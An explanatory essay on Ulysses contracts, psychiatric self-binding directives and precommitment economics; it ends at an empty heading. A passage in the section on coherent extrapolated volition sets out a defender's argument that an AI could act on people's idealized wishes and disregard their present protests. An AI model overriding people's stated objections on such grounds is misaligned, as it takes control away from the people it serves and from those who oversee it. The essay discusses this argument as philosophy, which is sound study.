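# Ulysses contracts and advance directives as models for deferring to a reflective self

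## What it means to bind a later self, and why the question arises for AI

In a Ulysses contract, a person authorizes others to hold them to an earlier decision and to ignore a later attempt to withdraw it. The term belongs mainly to medical ethics and mental health law. A person with a recurring mental illness may ask doctors to admit them to hospital during the next episode even if they refuse at the time. A person who fears dementia may refuse, years ahead, treatment that they might later seem to want. Ulysses contracts are one form of precommitment, which means acting now to limit or penalize one's own later choices. They also bear on a proposal that a powerful AI should follow the wishes people would have on reflection instead of their current wishes.

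The term "Ulysses contract" comes from the twelfth book of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses, the Greek Odysseus, has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe has warned him about them and told him that he alone may listen. He passes the warning on to his crew and orders them to tie him upright to the mast, and to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. Then he stops their ears with wax. The Sirens call to him by name and promise that he will sail on wiser, since they know everything that happened at Troy and everything still to happen on earth. He longs to listen and signals to the crew to untie him, nodding and frowning because they can't hear him. Two of the men, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

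Every arrangement of this kind has the same six working parts:

- an authorizing self, who makes the decision and asks others to hold to it (Ulysses before the song reaches him);
- a bound self, who later wants something else (Ulysses at the mast);
- an enforcer, who carries out the decision against the bound self's wishes (the crew);
- a trigger, the event on which the enforcer must act (the plea for release);
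- the content, or what the enforcer must then do (leave him tied, and add rope);
- a way out, the condition on which the binding ends (the ship is out of earshot).

In the medical cases, a written document links the authorizing self to the bound self. The then-self is the person who wrote it, and the now-self is the person to whom others apply it. Neither term implies that there are two persons. In Homer's version, Ulysses never tells the crew when to untie him and they work it out for themselves, but a bank or a hospital has to put in writing when the binding ends.

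In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) defines a Ulysses contract as one in which A gets B to agree to act later so that A abides by A's earlier intentions, and to ignore A's later attempt to rescind the authorization. The second promise is unusual because someone who asks a friend for a favour can ordinarily call it off, and a friend who carries on regardless is no longer doing a favour. So a Ulysses contract needs some account of why A's later will lacks the authority that A's earlier will had, and philosophers have offered several rival accounts.

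In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Pelc considers the same puzzle from the crew's position and asks how they know which Ulysses to trust. Homer makes this easy for them, because the warning comes from a goddess and the wax in their ears keeps out both the song and anything Ulysses might say in its favour. But the Sirens tempt him with knowledge, and the Dickinson College Commentaries point out that bards offer the same thing elsewhere in the poem. If the crew could have heard Ulysses, he might have argued sincerely that he was about to learn something worth the delay. Outside the poem, most enforcers can hear the person they are restraining and have to judge that person's arguments.

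### A saver, a psychiatric patient and a law professor

The mildest cases concern money. A saver in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, might be putting money aside for Christmas but expect to spend it before then. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by the economists Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, describes an account they designed for such people with a local bank. The customer chose either a month or a sum, and could not withdraw anything until the month came or the balance reached the sum. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only added feature. Of 710 clients who received the offer, 202 took it. A customer could get the money out early by bringing a hospital bill, a death certificate for a relative, or official papers showing a move out of the area, but nobody did so in the first six months. A customer saving towards a sum could also have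 evaded the lock by briefly borrowing the missing amount from a friend and withdrawing the whole balance, though Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had. A saver who asks for the money in November is fully competent, and if the bank refuses, its only reason is a form the saver signed earlier.

The cases closest to the myth come from psychiatry. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has had about twenty hospital admissions. His manic episodes last a few months each, and during one of them he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. His family can see an episode coming, but in its early days P resists treatment and seems to be in control, so clinicians usually judge that he does not meet the threshold for compulsion. By the time they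 act, the damage is well under way. For three years P has therefore repeatedly asked, when well, to be compulsorily admitted at the very start of an episode, even though he hates compulsory treatment and expects it to be harrowing. He lists the signs that should trigger admission: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling, and talk about philosophical questions.

P wants what lawyers and psychiatrists call a self-binding directive. An advance directive is a statement, made while a person can decide, of how others are to treat them when they no longer can. A psychiatric advance directive covers future mental health crises, and in it the person may request some treatments and refuse others. It becomes self-binding when the person asks for involuntary admission or treatment even if they refuse it during the crisis. In England, where P lives, such a directive is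 less binding than its name suggests. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a request that should inform the professionals who decide about detention but leaves the decision with them. P can specify fairly precisely when his directive should apply and what should then happen, but he can't be sure that the professionals will carry it out.

The third setting is dementia. In *Changing the Paradigm of Advance Directives to Avoid Prolonged Dementia*, the American law professor Cantor (2017) published the directive he had written for himself. It takes effect when he can no longer read and understand a newspaper or a checkbook. From then on he refuses everything that would prolong his life, including ventilators, dialysis and even antibiotics, but accepts relief of pain and distress. Carers may feed him by hand only if he seems to welcome it. He wants the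 directive treated as revoked only if he revokes it while still capable of a considered choice, and he asks his agents not to coax his later self into contradicting it.

Cantor's reason is dignity and the wish to leave behind the memory of a thinking person. He does not predict that he will suffer. In *Is It Immoral for Me to Dictate an Accelerated Death* (2015), he had already granted that his later self may have forgotten the principle and be living placidly, in which case he is trying to "engineer the death of an uncomprehending, non-suffering person who wants to live". He thinks he is entitled to do this. The saver and P can both say afterwards whether they are glad that someone held them to their decision. Cantor's agents cannot expect him to give them this later endorsement, or ratification.

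### Capacity, substituted judgment and precedent autonomy

Doctors and courts sort these cases chiefly by decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Hawkins and Charland (2020) explain in *Decision-Making Capacity*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes adults can make their own medical decisions. They list the four abilities into which specialists most often divide capacity: understanding the facts, appreciating one's own situation, reasoning about the options, and making a choice. Some specialists add a fifth element, having values to decide by. Capacity is specific to a decision, so someone may be unable to settle a complicated medical question but still able to decide everyday matters. People who lose capacity during mania often regain it in about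 a month, according to Gergel and Owen, whereas progressive dementia removes it permanently.

When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate has to decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox order of steps. If the patient left an advance directive on the matter, the surrogate follows it. If there is none, the surrogate tries to work out from the patient's past decisions and values what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. Only if there is too little evidence for that, or if the patient never had capacity, does the surrogate decide by the patient's best interests, meaning what would be good for the patient.

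The reason to put the directive first is what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called precedent autonomy, the claim that respecting a person's self-rule can require following their earlier decisions after they have lost capacity. Gergel and Owen repeat his example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood products in advance and later, in a deranged state, pleads for a transfusion. Dworkin holds that the refusal stands. American law leans the same way, at least on paper. In *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025), a debate over an invented patient, Cantor argues that every American jurisdiction has accepted the principle. Choi, arguing the other side, doubts that it should settle the matter when the patient is asking to live.

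Precedent autonomy fits Cantor's own directive well, since by the time it applies he will presumably have lost the capacity to reconsider it. It does not apply to the saver. P's case is in between, because he asks for admission "even if I seem to still have some control", and at that early stage he may well have capacity. A directive is capacity-sensitive if it overrides later refusals only when the person lacks capacity, and capacity-insensitive if it overrides competent refusals too. Gergel and Owen favour the capacity-sensitive form. P made his request so that others could act early, and this form leaves open how early they could do so.

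### The proposal for AI

The best-known version of the AI proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a first superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they diverge or conflict. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes might favour a quite different system, and the machine would then rewrite or replace itself. If those wishes were against having extrapolated wishes carried out at all, it would shut down in an orderly way. The proposal was partly meant to allow for moral growth. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations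 may be horrified by some practice that looks harmless today, so an AI tied to present opinion, or to its programmers' favourite principles, could make present mistakes permanent.

An AI built on this plan would sometimes do things that people living today would refuse if asked. They could fairly complain that something was overruling them while claiming to speak for them. Yudkowsky takes this complaint seriously when the helpers are human, and writes that one should not believe a politician who claims to follow a man's true wishes while the man himself protests. A defender of the proposal might cite Ulysses in reply. His crew ignore his present demand, and most readers think they serve him by doing so, because he asked them to. If people could ask an AI to treat them the same way, it might have their consent to disregard their later protests. The defender can add that people have grounds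 for such a request. P knows from past episodes that his judgment will fail, and humankind knows from its history that its moral judgment has failed before.

Much depends on whether the agent follows a person's stated, predicted, or idealized wishes. Stated wishes are what the person did say. Predicted wishes are what they would have said if asked. Idealized wishes are what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected more carefully, and the reflective self is the hypothetical version of the person who holds those wishes. Suppose that Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness arrives at the hospital unconscious. If she carries a signed card refusing blood, the doctors have her stated wish. If she has no card, but her family report that she has twice turned down a transfusion, the doctors can predict her refusal with some confidence. A doctor who asked for her idealized wish would have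 to consider whether she would have kept her faith with more knowledge and years to think, and might conclude that she would take the blood. A surrogate using substituted judgment does not ask that question and takes her values as they were.

Idealization can be slight. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B corrects for one false belief and leaves his aims unchanged. Yudkowsky grades such cases by their "distance" from the actual person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before he saw the point. At long distance, the conclusion would be incomprehensible to him as he is now. Yudkowsky would limit human beings to short distance when they act for one another, and if Fred has heard the argument and still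 disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky does not hold an AI to the same limit.

The Philippine bank, P's doctors and Cantor's agents would all be acting on stated wishes. Surrogates without a directive rely on predicted wishes, and coherent extrapolated volition relies on idealized ones. The defender's suggestion combines stated and idealized wishes. A person would state now that an AI should later follow their idealized wishes, even when the person objects. The authorization would be as explicit as Ulysses's order to his crew, but neither the person nor anyone else would yet have worked out what it required.

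## How precommitment works and what it assumes

People have a reason to bind themselves only if they expect to want something later that they now want to prevent. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) uses the example of a hotel room to distinguish this from an ordinary change of appetite. Normally, if he knows he will want to watch a film in the evening, he makes sure the room has a television. But sometimes he asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

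### Preference reversal

A preference reversal occurs when someone ranks two options one way from a distance and the other way close up, without having learned anything new about either. Strotz gave the classic economic account in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with Ulysses's order to his crew. He imagines a man who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of years and draws up the plan that looks best to him today. Strotz finds that when the man reconsiders the plan later, he generally won't follow it, even if everything he expected has come true.

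The cause is how the man discounts the future. He may give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the day approaches. But he may also give the champagne less weight because September is far off, and this discount shrinks as September gets closer. If the weights of different dates grow in different proportions as time passes, their order of importance can change. Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate, where each extra day of delay takes off the same fraction of the value, rules this out. He doubted that people naturally discount this way. He supposed that most are born overvaluing whatever is near, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

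In *Specious Reward*, the psychiatrist Ainslie (1975) took up Strotz's curve, which falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Earlier writers had mostly attributed impulsive choices to improvidence or a defect of will. According to a review of his later book, *Breakdown of Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ainslie later collected evidence from animal studies, human experiments, clinical observation and neuroanatomy that the curve is a hyperbola.

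The usual formula for hyperbolic discounting is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its size, D is the delay in days, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. For example, a woman with k = 1 might have to choose between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 12.

| Day on which she considers the choice | Value of 10 units on day 10 | Value of 15 units on day 12 |
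|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.88 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

On day 0 she intends to wait for the larger reward. On day 7 she values the two equally, and after that she prefers the smaller one, which by day 10 seems twice as good.

Exponential discounting, which uses a constant rate, does not produce this reversal. If a reward keeps a fraction d of its value for each day of delay, the larger reward is always worth 1.5 × d² times as much as the smaller one. With d = 0.9, the ratio is 1.215, and she prefers to wait on every day. With d = 0.8, it is 0.96, and she prefers the smaller reward on every day. She is impatient in the second case, but she never disagrees with her earlier self, so she has no reason to bind herself in advance.

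The hyperbolic discounter can keep to her plan by agreeing to a penalty in advance. Suppose she signs a contract on day 0 that will charge her on day 10 if she takes the smaller reward. On day 10 that reward is worth 10 minus the charge, and waiting is worth 5, so any charge above 5 is enough. If the charge is 6, she compares 4 with 5, waits, and never pays. The timing of the charge also matters. If it were due on day 12, she would discount it on day 10 just as she discounts the larger reward, so it would have to exceed 15 to make her wait.

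Reversals like hers don't prove that preferences change. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same experimental results with preferences that stay consistent over time. In their model, resisting a temptation within reach takes effort, so people would rather not have it within reach. This gives them a reason to lock the money away even though no later self ranks the options differently. Ashraf and colleagues accept that their savings trial supports either model. Most writing on Ulysses contracts assumes a real conflict between an earlier and a later will, and choices between sums of money are not enough to establish one.

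### Who sees the reversal coming

Strotz describes three responses to the problem. A person who doesn't notice that he keeps abandoning his plans becomes a "spendthrift". One who does notice can either precommit or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Later economists call people naive if they fail to foresee their own reversals and sophisticated if they foresee them.

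Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, explain the difference between naive and sophisticated people with an example adapted from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. Someone has to write a report, which would take 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and any effort feels twice as large on the day itself. On Thursday, starting at once feels like 2, so the naive writer waits, expecting to do the job on Friday, when it will take 1.5. On Friday, starting feels like 3 and waiting until Saturday feels like 2.25, so the writer waits again. The sophisticated writer knows on Thursday that they would put it off on Friday, so they compare 2 with 2.25 and start immediately. Foresight doesn't help if Thursday and Friday are the only days. Both writers then wait, because the sophisticated one is just as biased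 towards the present.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if present effort feels b times as large as it is, a sophisticated person never spends more than b times the least effort needed to finish a task. A naive person's wasted effort can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and people who know they are biased but underestimate the bias can do just as badly. When the task is to collect rewards, it is sophisticated people who can do exponentially badly, because someone who expects to give in later anyway has less reason to hold out now.

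Partial awareness matters most for commitment contracts. Suppose the woman in the worked example believes her k is 0.5 when it is really 1. She expects the larger reward to be worth 7.5 to her on day 10, so she predicts that she will be tempted and that a charge of 3 will stop her. On day 10, waiting is actually worth only 5 to her, so she takes the 10 units, pays the charge, and is left with 7. Without the contract she would have had 10. If she believed her k was 0.2, she would expect no reversal and sign nothing.

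In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster built a theory of imperfect rationality on people's knowledge of their own weakness. A perfectly rational Ulysses would sail past the Sirens without ropes, but Homer's Ulysses knows he is weak and uses indirect means to get the same result. Elster defines binding oneself as doing something at one time that makes one more likely to carry out a decision at another. The act must set up a causal process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. According to Schelling, Elster also held that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and sets traps for the other, which is absorbed in the moment. Elster later warned that constitutions, a favourite analogy for self-binding, mostly bind other people.

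Some philosophers think a resolution should be enough. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) considers someone who wants five minutes on social media but knows that, once logged on, he will want thirty. A consistent planner stays off and settles for his second choice. A person who binds himself installs an app that cuts him off after five minutes, and gets what he wanted minus the cost of the app. A resolute chooser decides on five minutes and keeps to it. Pettigrew objects that a rule of always keeping to one's plans would make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them, and he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should bind us so tightly. An app binds its user just as tightly, but he can choose one that covers only social media and only today.

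### Removing options, adding penalties, delegating

Schelling lists many ways of removing an option, most of them domestic. People keep liquor, sleeping pills, a gun or the car keys out of the house. They choose restaurants that serve no desserts, and some have had their jaws wired shut. The locked savings account in Mindanao also removes an option. People who use these devices don't need to know how strong the temptation will be, because the devices work against weak and strong temptations alike. But they are just as effective at stopping someone who has a good reason to take the option. Schelling imagines someone who has given up his driving licence and then has to drive in an emergency. The Mindanao bank's documented exceptions were meant for such cases.

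A penalty leaves the option open but attaches a loss to taking it. Schelling's examples are bets among friends about weight or cigarettes, and deposits that a smoker forfeits by smoking. Someone with a good enough reason can pay and go ahead, so penalties work better when something unexpected happens. But the person has to guess in advance how large a penalty will be enough, and someone has to collect it. Schelling observes that in a bet with a real friend, the stake is respect more than money. A mere acquaintance may never collect, since a court won't enforce the bet, so it helps to give the money to a third party at the start.

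The remaining method is to give the decision to someone else. A child who can't pull out a loose tooth asks a friend to pull the string. Strotz mentions firms that manage the money of actors and other high earners. Unlike a lock or a fixed charge, an agent can listen and tell an emergency from a craving. But the agent must also be ready to refuse the person who appointed them, and the law makes this difficult. In the United States, Schelling explains, nobody can legally authorize a weight-loss resort to keep them there after they ask to leave. They can agree to pay the resort only if it succeeds in keeping them, but the staff may not block the door. A legal promise needs a second party, who can always release the person who made it, so people who make a promise to themselves can release themselves whenever they like. Enlisting in the army is binding because the army has its own interest in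 holding recruits to the contract.

Schelling considers changing the law so that people could make contracts from which they could not release the other party. If someone bound by such a contract screamed to be let out, an inspector would check why and, if the reason was only cigarettes, certify that the contract was working as intended. Schelling sees several dangers in the idea. The "wrong" self might sign first and secure its right to keep drink in the office. A man who has sworn off smoking might learn that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, but the contract would still bind him because it was designed to hold even if he changed his mind. Schelling worries most that employers, judges and spouses would start demanding such vows. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilization.

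Strotz's analysis assumes that everything turns out as expected. He thought the possibility of surprises explains why people don't precommit more often, since anyone unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep options open.

### Field experiments

In the best-known trial, in Mindanao, 28 percent of the bank clients offered a locked account opened one. Ashraf and colleagues had first surveyed 1,777 of the bank's current and former clients, asking each to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and the larger sum in seven. About 27 percent were more patient in the second choice, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But about 20 percent were more patient in the first, so some of the answers were probably noise. Women who showed the predicted pattern were about 16 percentage points more likely to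 open the account. For men the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers compared clients assigned to receive the offer with a control group, and with a third group who received the same home visit and encouragement to save but no offer of a locked account. After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their balances by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than the control group, or roughly 81 percent of their earlier savings. That difference is only weakly significant, and the difference from the visit-only group is not significant. The share of clients who increased their savings substantially is firmer evidence, because a few large deposits can't distort it. Clients assigned to the offer were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to raise their balance by over a fifth, and 6 points more likely than the visit-only group.

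Half of the 202 accounts never received a second deposit, so most of the gain must have come from a minority. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target sum, six reached it within the year. Of the 110 whose chosen month had arrived, 109 rolled the money over into another term, which is the closest thing in the trial to ratification.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter account with another bank in Mindanao. Of 913 people assigned at random, half were offered an instalment account that committed them to fixed deposits every week or two, with a penalty they chose themselves. A quarter were offered a locked account like the earlier one, and the rest were offered neither. If a client fell three deposits behind on the instalment account, the bank closed it and returned the savings minus the penalty, which it presented as a gift to charity. Some 27 percent of those offered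 the instalment account took it up, compared with 42 percent for the locked one. By the date people had set for their goal, the offer of the instalment account had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, and the offer of the locked account by 148 pesos. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, reports a gain of 1,392 pesos among people who opened the instalment account.

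Yet 55 percent of the instalment savers defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. John doubts that they were simply unlucky, because 35 of the 63 defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas illnesses and lost jobs were spread over the months of saving. Four in five clients had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John concludes that many of them knew they had a problem with saving but underestimated it, like the woman who sets her charge at 3. Her survey data fit this explanation. Among people whose answers showed a reversal, those who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default, while those who reported a lot mostly stayed away. But clients with little say over the household budget also defaulted more often, so some may have defaulted because of opposition at home rather than their own impatience.

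The locked account harmed people less visibly. Of those who opened it, 79 percent never made another deposit. Those who had chosen a target sum could not get their opening deposit back, and the bank's fees on dormant accounts would eventually consume it.

Deposit contracts can also help smokers on average while most of those who sign them lose money. In a Philippine trial by Giné and colleagues (2010), smokers paid into an account for six months and then took a nicotine test, and those who failed lost the money. John reports that 11 percent accepted the contract and that offering it raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points. Two thirds of those who signed failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average.

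| Contract | Took it up | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment savings with a chosen penalty | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Smokers' deposit, lost on a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% | the savings |
| Bets on one's own weight loss | only bettors studied | 20% | $143 on average |
| Pledge never to miss the gym for 14 days | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Prepaid check-ups for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% attended at least one | the prepaid fee |
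| Data-entry pay that halves below a target | 36% | 97% | half a day's earnings |

The studies measure follow-through differently, and a smoker who fails the test may still have smoked less for six months. Even so, in four of the six studies, fewer than half of the participants followed through. The data-entry workers were the clear exception. John points out that their employer set the large penalty and they chose cautious targets, so they didn't have to guess how large a penalty they needed to discipline themselves.

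### Two rankings and no verdict

A contract clearly harms a saver who pays the penalty and saves nothing. The woman who sets her charge at 3 ends up with 7 units instead of 10 on the same day, which is worse by her rankings on both day 0 and day 10. A charge of 6 is harder to judge, because it gets her the larger reward she wanted on day 0 but leaves her on day 10 with something she then values at 5, when she could have had 10. Economists would normally judge this second contract by her day 0 ranking and call it a success. John does this openly, measuring welfare from a point before the saving begins because that viewpoint favours no particular period. On day 10, the woman could reply that it leaves out how much the present matters to her.

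Strotz saw that his theory could not settle which of a person's selves should decide. He compares a person over time to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each year the eldest divides up the income and then dies, and the next brother takes over with favourites of his own. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes has to ask which brother's wishes count. Strotz was willing to let people bind themselves if the binding began a couple of years ahead, since he trusted their judgment when they compared two distant dates. But he thought the ethical issues "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

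Schelling tested the question on a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to, though he is lucid and knows what will happen to the wound if they stop. He also knows better than they do what he is about to feel. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he was saying so in comfort. He decided that he had no way to determine whether an hour of such pain is worse than death, and that when he sides with the sailors he is only "taking sides". He also rejected Elster's suggestion that the self who plans ahead is the authentic one. He argued that both selves can be authentic, in which case the problem is how to deal fairly with two parties who have opposite needs. The sailors would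 have to decide how much weight to give each Ahab's plea, and they could not work that out from a discount curve.

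## Why an earlier decision might outrank a later one

A psychiatric patient known as J.S. put a research unit in much the same position as Ulysses's crew. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case, which the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report* published in 1982. J.S. had consented to take an experimental drug but refused to continue during the study. The unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so the staff withdrew him from the study. When he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

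The lawyer was applying the ordinary rule, under which a patient who consents to an operation on Monday can call it off on Tuesday without giving a reason. A surgeon who operated anyway would usually be committing an assault. Promises work in a similar way. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, observes that most people think anyone of sound mind can waive any promise made to them. That makes Ulysses's order harder to defend than it looks. His crew promised to keep him tied and to ignore his pleas, but they made both promises to him. If he can release them from the first, he can presumably release them from the second too.

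If Ulysses also made a promise to himself, he could release himself from it, as Schelling pointed out, so that promise doesn't explain why his earlier decision should outrank his later one. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, argues that a duty to oneself can provide a real reason to act even though one's present self can waive it. This may explain what is wrong with casually dropping a resolution. But Ulysses seems to be waiving the duty in front of his crew, and they need to know why his plea doesn't count.

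John Stuart Mill argued that the state should refuse to enforce agreements that irrevocably restrict future liberty. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) summarizes his example of someone who asks to be sold into slavery. Respect for the person's freedom seems to favour granting the request, but granting it would destroy the freedom that was the reason for granting it. Standing and Lawlor agree that such a contract should be void, but reply that a psychiatric contract can restrict a patient briefly, in specified circumstances, and leave the patient free to cancel it when well. This works against Mill's argument, which depends on permanence, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about withdrawal. If a competent woman refuses to stay in hospital, the staff need a reason to keep her there even for a week.

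### Three people who change their minds

Philosophers have offered several such reasons, and they lead to different verdicts on three cases.

Parfit imagines a smoker who asks a friend to promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. Parfit thinks the friend may refuse when the smoker later begs, because addiction clouds judgment. He says the same of extreme stress, pain and the temptation Odysseus faced.

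Suppose P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, is entering mania. The doctors he had asked to admit him early in an episode arrive to find him talking fast and about to go travelling. He tells them coherently that he feels fine and wants them to leave.

In Parfit's other case, a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he changes his mind and begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

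### The later self lacks capacity

Withdrawing consent is a decision, and it requires the same abilities as giving consent. If a patient in full mania can't weigh up whether to leave hospital, his refusal doesn't withdraw his earlier consent, and the last decision he was able to make still stands. This is true even if his earlier self was no wiser or more genuine. Even some firm critics of Ulysses contracts accept this reasoning. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) reject the contracts for people with that condition, which involves rapid changes of emotion and recurrent impulses to self-harm, but allow that they may suit illnesses whose episodes take away capacity, such as mania.

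Lawyers were more doubtful when doctors and ethicists first discussed these contracts. The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser wrote two early critiques in the 1980s. According to Lundahl and colleagues, she and another legal writer, Audrey Macklin, saw a basic problem in treating an initial consent as absolutely binding on a patient who now resists, and thought it legally dubious to rank prior wishes above present ones. Dresser and others also worried that the patient might genuinely have changed their mind. A finding of incapacity answers that worry only if it is reliable.

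Assessments of capacity are least reliable at the point when the person who wrote the directive wants others to act. Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, identify the main concern about such directives as how to be certain that a person's capacity is impaired when the directive calls for earlier treatment. A diagnosis is not enough to establish this. Lundahl and colleagues cite the MacArthur study of the 1990s, in which most patients with schizophrenia or depression were competent to decide about their treatment. Incompetence was associated with disorganized thinking rather than with delusions or hallucinations alone.

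Even Ulysses might pass a capacity assessment. Standing and Lawlor imagine him telling the assessor that he knows everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died on the rocks. He adds that this proves only that the attempt is very risky, and that he would rather die trying to be the first to live among the Sirens than die any other way. He understands the facts, reasons from them and states a choice, and assessors are not supposed to fail people for reaching a conclusion they dislike. The smoker would pass more easily, since he can describe what cigarettes do to the lungs even while asking for one. His judgment may be clouded, as Parfit says, but adults with clouded judgment are normally free to make bad decisions.

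If incapacity were the only ground for enforcing a contract, P's doctors would often have to wait, and the smoker's friend would have to hand over the cigarettes.

### The later self is less competent

Standing and Lawlor try to justify acting before a patient loses capacity. Their example is Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. After a long spell without symptoms, Lucy decides she no longer needs her medication and stops taking it. She grows distrustful, then paranoid, and hears voices. Eventually she disappears and lives on the streets until the police take her to an emergency room. Doctors stabilize her, and she goes back to work. Standing and Lawlor call the stage between remission and relapse "spiralling". A spiralling patient's mood and priorities shift and her reasoning gets worse, but she can often still pass a test of competence, their term for capacity.

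Standing and Lawlor argue that competence, unlike being two-legged, comes in degrees. A guitarist, for example, becomes more competent with practice. Doctors and courts use a threshold, but a threshold has to be on some scale, and Standing and Lawlor think the scale can only be competence itself. Lucy may therefore be above the threshold both when she signs a contract and when she refuses treatment, yet be much less competent the second time. Doctors could compare her competence at the two times, or they could keep the threshold but set it higher for patients who have a contract, as they might for a difficult decision or one with grave consequences.

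On its own, the comparison would justify too much. Most people decide better in the morning than at midnight, but no one thinks a decision made in the morning is grounds for locking them up at midnight. Raising the threshold has a different problem. The person trying to cancel the contract is competent, and it seems circular to make cancelling harder because the contract exists. Standing and Lawlor can reply that the contract is also evidence. Lucy wrote it because she has relapsed before, knows how her judgment goes wrong, and wants to protect what matters most to her. That gives doctors a specific reason to distrust her refusal that they don't have with someone who is merely tired.

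Standing and Lawlor also appeal to soft paternalism, which permits interference with a choice only to make sure that it is informed and voluntary. Someone who sees a man walking onto a damaged bridge, and has no way to warn him, may hold him back until it is clear that he knows about the damage. If he still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. A crew of soft paternalists could likewise tell Ulysses that he may sail back to the Sirens once he is out of earshot. But the man on the bridge loses only a minute and can get free by explaining himself. A spiralling patient can't get free that way, and by the time she is stable enough for the staff to believe her, they have already given her the treatment she refused.

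Standing and Lawlor accept that forcing treatment on someone is generally worse than failing to treat them, but deny that this excuses a doctor who ignores a vulnerable patient's contract. They compare the doctor to a father who deliberately lets his baby starve. He behaves no better than one who smothers her, because she depends on him and he has a duty to feed her. The doctor may likewise be guilty of neglect. Standing and Lawlor concede that this argument alone shows only that forcing treatment and withholding it are both wrong, so they rely on the likely harm of a relapse to decide between them.

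Some patients who refuse treatment have sincerely changed their minds. To distinguish them from the rest, Standing and Lawlor compare two versions of a patient called Jack. In one, Jack makes an appointment and tells his psychiatrist that he wants to cancel his contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says that he has stopped taking his medication, and he insists that he is fine. The first Jack has probably changed his mind and the second probably hasn't. The circumstances of a refusal are sensible evidence of whether a patient has changed his mind, but relying on them would fail a patient who reconsiders for good reasons on the day the doctors arrive.

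Standing and Lawlor's argument can support early admission for P. They also count addiction as an episodic illness, so the argument may cover the smoker if his craving is severe. It does not support the young nobleman, because his older self is as competent as he ever was and could make any number of appointments.

### Control over time

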